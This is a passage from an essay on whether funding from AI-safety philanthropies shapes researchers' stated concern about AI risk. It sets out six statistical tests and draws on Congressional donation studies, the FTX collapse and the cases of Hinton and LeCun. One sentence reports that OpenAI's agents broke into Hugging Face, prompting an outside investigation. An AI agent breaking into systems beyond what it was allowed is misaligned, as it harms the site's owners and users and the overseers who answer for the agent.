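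Nearly a third of the original group dropped the concern, so a defender would also be wrong to take the same 94% as a sign of how well it has survived years of scrutiny. Similarly, an AI company can look steadier than it is if employees who become alarmed resign without saying why, because those who remain will seem calmer than the staff as a whole was.

The 20 who stopped worrying and left matter to both sides. They are evidence that the case for concern did not convince everyone who studied it closely, and that funding did not keep them in the field once they stopped believing in the danger. Finding them would mean tracing everyone who received an early grant or joined an early training cohort, including those who have not written about AI since.

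## Which patterns would count against independence

If money shapes what researchers say about AI, their statements should change when their funding changes. Six patterns would be evidence of that influence. Honest researchers would sometimes produce the same patterns, so a critic has to show that these patterns occur more often than they would if money had no influence.

### Six patterns and their innocent explanations

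Picture a researcher who has called AI harmless for years, and who begins to warn of extinction eight months after a first grant from a safety philanthropy. If similar researchers without grants haven't changed their views, the grant looks responsible, much as payments did in the studies of doctors. But the grant may have bought time to study the question, and the researcher may have found the answer alarming. Or the researcher was already growing worried, and applied for that reason. Telling these apart takes dated statements from well before the grant, the date of the first contact with the funder, and a group of unfunded researchers who started out with the same views. The estimate is then

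effect of grants = change among funded researchers − change among unfunded researchers

Suppose the share of researchers concerned about AI risk rises from 20% to 50% among the funded, and from 20% to 40% among the unfunded over the same years. At most 10 points of the 30-point rise among the funded are then due to the grants. A critic who looked only at the funded group would attribute all 30 points to the grants.

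Researchers might also warn less about AI risk after their funding ends. But people who lose a grant often take a job in another field and no longer have a reason to write about AI, and their departure tends to go unnoticed. A foundation may also decline to renew a grant because the researcher has already lost interest. The useful cases are those where the funding ended for a reason unrelated to the researcher, such as a donor's bankruptcy. Even then, somebody would have to trace the people who have left AI.

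If a foundation becomes more worried about AI and its grantees do too a few months later, the grantees may be taking their opinions from their funder. But both may have seen the same new AI systems, or the foundation may have learned from the grantees, as Karnofsky may have learned from Russell. It would be stronger evidence against independence if a foundation and then its grantees became less worried while most of the field was growing more alarmed. Testing this would require the views of researchers with other funders, as well as dated records of the foundation's views, preferably internal ones, because grantees may hear of a change before the public does.

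The most convincing evidence would come from comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. If a panel ranks 300 proposals and funds the best 37, the people ranked 35th and 40th are probably much alike, and which of them got the money depends a good deal on luck. If the narrow winners were far more worried about AI risk than the narrow losers three years later, the grants would be the most likely cause, though this might be because they paid for research that found something alarming. The comparison requires the panel's rankings, which funders seldom publish, and a record of which losers found money elsewhere.

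It also requires many applicants. Suppose ten people just won a grant and ten just missed, and eight of the winners later express concern but only four of the others. If the grants had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. A single grant round is therefore too small, and a funder would have to combine the results of many rounds.

A funder's influence can also show in what researchers leave out. For example, grantees might criticise every AI company except the one their funder has invested in. But that company may have behaved better, or the grantees may know less about it. To rule out these explanations, one would compare how often funded and unfunded researchers objected to similar conduct at several companies.

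Finally, researchers who warn the public of catastrophe might tell their colleagues that they don't believe in it. Emails to that effect would do more damage than any pattern of dates. Milder remarks would prove much less. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can sincerely call it an emergency in public and also tell a friend that things will probably turn out fine. Private messages usually come to light through leaks and lawsuits, which give a poor sample, so a survey might do better. Each grantee would toss a coin in private, answer "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and on tails say honestly whether they had exaggerated their concern in public. No single "yes" would then incriminate anyone, but

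share answering yes = ½ + (½ × share who have exaggerated)

If 56% of 200 grantees answered "yes", the estimated share who had exaggerated would be 12%, plus or minus about 14 points. The method could detect widespread pretence, but in a field this small it would miss pretence by only a few people.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Data needed | Use on AI researchers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| View changes soon after a first grant, but not among similar unfunded researchers | The grant paid for study, or the change had already begun | Dated statements before and after, and a comparison group | Individual cases only, such as Bengio's |
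| Concern fades when money stops | The person changed jobs, or lost interest first | Reasons why grants ended, and the later views of people who left | Apparently none |
| Views follow the funder's changes of mind | Both saw the same evidence, or the funder learned from grantees | Dated views of the funder, its grantees and other researchers | Apparently none |
| Narrow winners of grants diverge from narrow losers | The grant paid for alarming research | Panel rankings and later views of both groups | Apparently none |
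| Silence on matters awkward for the funder | The company behaved better, or the grantee knew less about it | Similar conduct at several companies, and who objected | Complaints, but apparently no systematic count |
| Private doubts behind public alarm | A modest risk can justify loud warnings | Private messages or a protected survey | Apparently none |

Nobody appears to have run any of the six tests on AI researchers with a proper comparison group. Economists and political scientists have run similar tests on the US Congress, where votes and donations are public by law.

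### Members of Congress who retire

*Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, by the economists Bronars and Lott (1997), used retirements from Congress to test whether donors buy votes or support people who already agree with them. Both explanations predict that members vote the way their donors would like. But members who are about to retire have little use for campaign donations, and donors have little reason to offer any. If donors had been paying them to vote against their own convictions, they should return to those convictions in their last term, whereas their votes should stay the same if donors had only supported members who already agreed with them.

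Bronars and Lott followed 661 members of the House of Representatives who served at least two terms between 1977 and 1990, 91 of whom retired. They tracked donations from political action committees, which collect money for candidates on behalf of companies, unions and campaign groups. Members who had been getting union money received 84% less of it in the term when they retired. Bronars and Lott measured votes using scores from 0 to 100 that five interest groups publish to show how often each member votes their way.

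The retiring members hardly changed how they voted. Those who lost more than half their union money voted with the unions 0.14 points more than before, though their support should have dropped if the money had been buying votes. Total donations from the committees fell by about $74,000 for the average retiring member, which implied a shift of at most 1.9 points in any of the five scores.

There were two exceptions. Members who lost donations from a national-security group voted its way somewhat less often. So did those who had relied unusually heavily on conservative groups, but only eight of the 661 members had done so.

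The test would fail if members decided to retire too late to change how they voted. On average they announced their retirement about a year before the election, and an earlier survey suggested that they had decided about eight months before that, so most had the greater part of a two-year term left. The test would also fail if members kept pleasing donors in the hope of a job. Bronars and Lott looked at what 27 members did after leaving and found little sign of this, though the sample is very small.

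They concluded that their tests "strongly reject" the idea that donations buy votes. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the estimate of 0.14 points for union money has a standard error of 2.58, so a true change of about 5 points in either direction would also fit the data.

The method detects only influence that ends when the payments do, and this limit matters more for AI. If a donor's early support had permanently won a member over, the member would have kept voting the same way in retirement and would have looked like a sincere ally all along. Similarly, researchers who are still worried after their grants end have given good evidence that they weren't pretending and that the money wasn't sustaining their concern, but the money may still have converted them in the first place.

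### Repeated votes on the same issue

Stratmann (2002), in *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?*, compared two House votes on the same question. In 1991 and again in 1998, members voted on whether to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act, a law from the 1930s that kept ordinary banking separate from investment banking. The reasoning behind such a comparison is easiest to see as an equation. Suppose that a member's support for repeal in a given year is

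support = lasting opinion + (b × donations that year) + other influences that year

Subtracting the first year from the second removes the lasting opinion, because it is the same in both:

change in support = (b × change in donations) + change in other influences

The estimate of b therefore comes from members whose donations changed, not from those who have always favoured deregulation and whom banks have always liked.

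Stratmann found that changes in donations led to changes in votes. Donations from competing interests partly offset each other, and junior legislators responded more than senior ones.

Others have since found much the same on other issues. Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian (2022), in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives*, studied two attempts to cut sugar subsidies. The first failed in 2013 by 206 votes to 221. The sugar industry then raised its donations to sitting members by more than half, and in 2018 a similar proposal lost by 137 to 278. Among the 93 districts whose vote switched, the estimated chance of supporting the cuts was about 75% for a member who received no sugar money and about 20% for one who received $15,500.

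In 32 of the districts, the switch came from a new member who opposed cuts that the previous one had supported. These districts saw the largest increases in sugar money, around 300%. But the effect remained when Grier and colleagues looked only at the 53 members who voted both times and switched.

The equation controls only for opinions that stay the same. If a member was already coming to favor the sugar industry and the industry noticed, it might have donated more to that member, and the donation would then appear to have caused the vote.

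Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2020), in *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?*, tracked House members who had voted for the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and later voted to weaken it. Each $100,000 from the financial industry raised the odds that a Democrat would switch by 13.9%. This is a modest effect, since it would raise a member's chance of switching from 20% to about 22%.

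An earlier version of that study, the Roosevelt Institute's *Fifty Shades of Green* (2017), found that members who left the House at the end of 2014 were much more likely to side with the banks. This complicates a test based on departures, because these members moved towards the donors even though they no longer needed donations for another House race. Some may have been thinking of their next job. A researcher whose grant has ended may likewise hope for another, so the grant's influence can continue after it ends.

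Bronars and Lott could be right about a member's general outlook and Stratmann about a particular vote, although their studies seem to conflict and Grier and colleagues call the wider literature mixed at best. One of the scores that Bronars and Lott used covered as many as 430 votes in a term, so a few bought votes on banking would barely change it. If something similar holds for AI researchers, money would be more likely to change what they say about a particular bill or company than whether they think AI is dangerous. The effect would probably also be larger among junior people, who have made fewer public statements that they would have to take back.

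A repeated-vote test for AI would involve asking the same researchers the same question every year or two and recording who was paying them at the time. The probability of human extinction from AI would be a suitable question, as long as the wording never changed, since a small change in wording has doubled the answer before. Surveys of AI researchers have included such questions more than once, but a median for the whole field can't show whether individuals changed their answers when their funding changed.

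### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and its Future Fund stopped paying grantees for a reason unrelated to their views on AI. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that some researchers at leading universities never received the money the fund had promised them, while others tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to. According to Fortune (2022), the fund's departing staff expected it to be unable to honour many of its grants.

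The bankruptcy should allow a better test than most because some grantees had received all their money by November, while others had only a promise. Which group a person fell into probably depended more on paperwork than on beliefs. Someone could compare what the two groups said about AI in the year before the bankruptcy and the year after. ChatGPT also came out that November, but both groups saw it, so its effect should largely cancel out.

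People who refused the fund's money would be another useful group, because the fund had chosen them too. Max Roser, the founder of the research website Our World in Data, told Fortune that the site's trustees had turned down an offer after looking into the fund. Our World in Data isn't an AI safety group, so its refusal wouldn't help much here, but a safety researcher's would.

If people who lost their grants stayed worried about AI, that would not be strong evidence of independence, because they could still benefit from holding that view. Other funders replaced some of the money. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees of the fund through career transitions, and it supported affected organisations separately. It was also the largest remaining funder, and it shared the fund's view of AI. A researcher who had just lost FTX money therefore had, if anything, more reason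 than before to sound worried about AI.

A finding that they became less worried would be more interesting but could also have an innocent explanation. FTX's founder had been the best-known donor in effective altruism, and some people may have stopped talking about AI risk because the connection embarrassed them, whatever they thought about AI. Those who had been paid in full would have felt the same embarrassment, which is a good reason to include them.

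Sample size is a harder problem. A study would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of people who are concerned. With 60 in each group, it could reliably detect only a fall to 70% or lower.

Nobody seems to have studied what these grantees later came to believe. A study would still be feasible, because the fund announced many of its grants by name and researchers leave a record of their views in papers, talks and posts. Both sides make claims about how money affects opinions in this field, and this is probably the best opportunity either has had to check those claims.

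### Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers without safety money

The simplest comparison is with people who worry about AI and have never needed a safety grant. The usual example is Geoffrey Hinton, who began to warn about AI when he left Google in the spring of 2023. His case is a counterexample to the crudest version of the critics' argument, that nobody would worry about AI without being paid to.

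Hinton's case doesn't show how many funded researchers would be worried without their grants. People name him in this debate because he is alarmed, so it would be unfair to treat him as typical of unfunded researchers and conclude that grants make no difference. It would also be unfair to treat the respondents to the London survey as typical and conclude that grants make a huge difference. Few of them named extinction or loss of control as their greatest worry, but most had never specialised in the subject.

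Hinton could also speak more freely than most grantees, such as a 25-year-old who needs a job next year, because he was in his seventies, famous, and financially secure after a decade at Google. But he had financial interests too, since Google had been paying him to work on AI.

The other difficulty is that money can influence people who never receive any, because they read work it paid for. For example, 10% of AI researchers might be concerned if no such money existed. The literature it paid for might raise this to 15% among all researchers, and a grant might raise it to 25% among recipients. Comparing funded with unfunded researchers would then show a gap of 10 points, although the money's full effect on grantees would be 15 points.

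A good comparison group would consist of researchers who matched the grantees before any grant in traits such as subject, seniority and views on AI. An easy improvement would be to ask respondents in the next large survey of AI researchers whether they have ever received money from a safety philanthropy, and in what year. That wouldn't show whether funders chose researchers who were already concerned or the money changed their views, but it would replace a few famous names with a representative sample.

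### Silence about AI companies

Like Moskovitz and Tallinn, FTX was a safety donor that invested in Anthropic, putting in about $500 million in 2022. Such investments give a donor a reason to avoid criticizing Anthropic, but no obvious reason to pay people to say that its technology might kill everyone. They are therefore poor evidence that money produced the researchers' concern, but a better reason to ask whether money has limited what concerned people are willing to say.

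Some people who take the risk seriously share that worry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and calls for others to take the lead. On this view, the money has made the movement too mild, whereas the White House memo said that effective altruism had manufactured the fear. Both charges could be partly true, but they predict different things. Grantees should be more extreme than other worried researchers if donors were paying them to raise alarm, and more moderate, particularly about Anthropic, if donors were protecting their investments.

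A study could compare funded and unfunded researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at about the same level, to see how many in each group favour halting the development of more powerful AI. A halt would cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal, far more than a rule requiring companies to test their models. If the funded researchers were much less likely to favour a halt, the donors' interests might be the reason. The foundation could also have picked moderate people to begin with, so the study would need evidence of what grantees thought of a halt before they were funded. A donor's sale of its shares would provide a further test, since grantees who had been holding back should then become more critical.

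Defenders can point to grantees who examine AI companies closely. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which, Stan reports, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. This shows that the foundation funds scrutiny of AI companies in general. It doesn't show much about whether grantees stay silent, because OpenAI asked for the investigation and the company Moskovitz invested in is Anthropic. A critical report on Anthropic that the company had not requested would be stronger evidence.

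The ties are likely to grow. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value, since much of the next round of donations will come from people who own shares in them. A donor can remove the personal gain by promising, as Moskovitz has, to give away all the returns, but the foundation's budget and the number of grants would still rise and fall with the share price.

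### Facts that prove little

A grant that follows a researcher's statement of concern doesn't count against independence on its own. Foundations look for people who share their concerns, so most grantees whose concern is sincere will have stated it before they were funded.

A shared funder does not count against independence. If one foundation has supported 70% of the people in a small specialty, there is about a 49% chance that two of them picked at random have both had its money. A chart that links every grantee to the same donor shows how concentrated the funding is, but not what any of them would have believed without it.

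One match with one of the six patterns is also weak evidence if the critic has searched for it. Suppose that each pattern appears by accident in 5% of independent researchers. Then the chance that a given researcher shows at least one of the six is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

A critic who checks the records of 100 researchers whose concern was independent should expect about 26 to look suspicious. Publishing only those 26 names would be very misleading. The critic should choose the pattern and the people before looking at the records, and should also report everyone who didn't fit the pattern.

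### Researchers who dismiss the risk and work for AI companies

AI companies pay far more researchers than safety philanthropy does, and they have an interest in what those researchers say because rules meant to prevent a catastrophe could delay their products. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if such rules cut the company's value by a tenth. A grant mostly pays for students and equipment, so the employee may well have a stronger personal incentive than the grant recipient.

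That conflict of interest doesn't show that the employee's scepticism is insincere, any more than a grant shows that a worried researcher is pretending. Yann LeCun worked for Meta while he argued that fears of AI taking over were misplaced. Meta may have hired him without caring about that opinion, or he may have chosen to build AI because he thought it was safe. Either would be a case of selection and wouldn't mean that his salary had changed his mind.

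The same tests can help check whether working for an AI company makes researchers less worried about AI risk. Researchers might become less worried soon after joining a company, while similar people who stayed at universities didn't. Their views might follow those of the chief executive. They might criticise rival companies but not their own, or be more frightened in private than in public. People who narrowly got a job at a company could also be compared with people who narrowly missed one. Innocent explanations are possible here too. Someone who becomes less worried after joining a company may have learned there that its systems are easier to control than outsiders think.

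Company employees may be easier to study than grantees, because shares usually vest on fixed dates. If financial interest were keeping people quiet, warnings should become more common in the months after employees' shares vest or after they sell them. Vesting dates don't depend on the state of AI, so new systems couldn't explain an increase after vesting, although some people might plan to resign on that date anyway.

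Hinton's record fits one of these patterns fairly well. He issued no prominent warnings during most of his decade at Google, then began warning the public as soon as he left. A critic of the industry could say that Google's money had kept him quiet. Hinton's own account partly supports this, since he has said he resigned so that he could speak without considering the effect on Google. But GPT-4 had come out only weeks earlier, and Bengio, whom Google did not employ, grew alarmed that same spring. Anyone who thinks new AI systems better explain Hinton's timing should consider that explanation just as seriously for a researcher with a safety grant.
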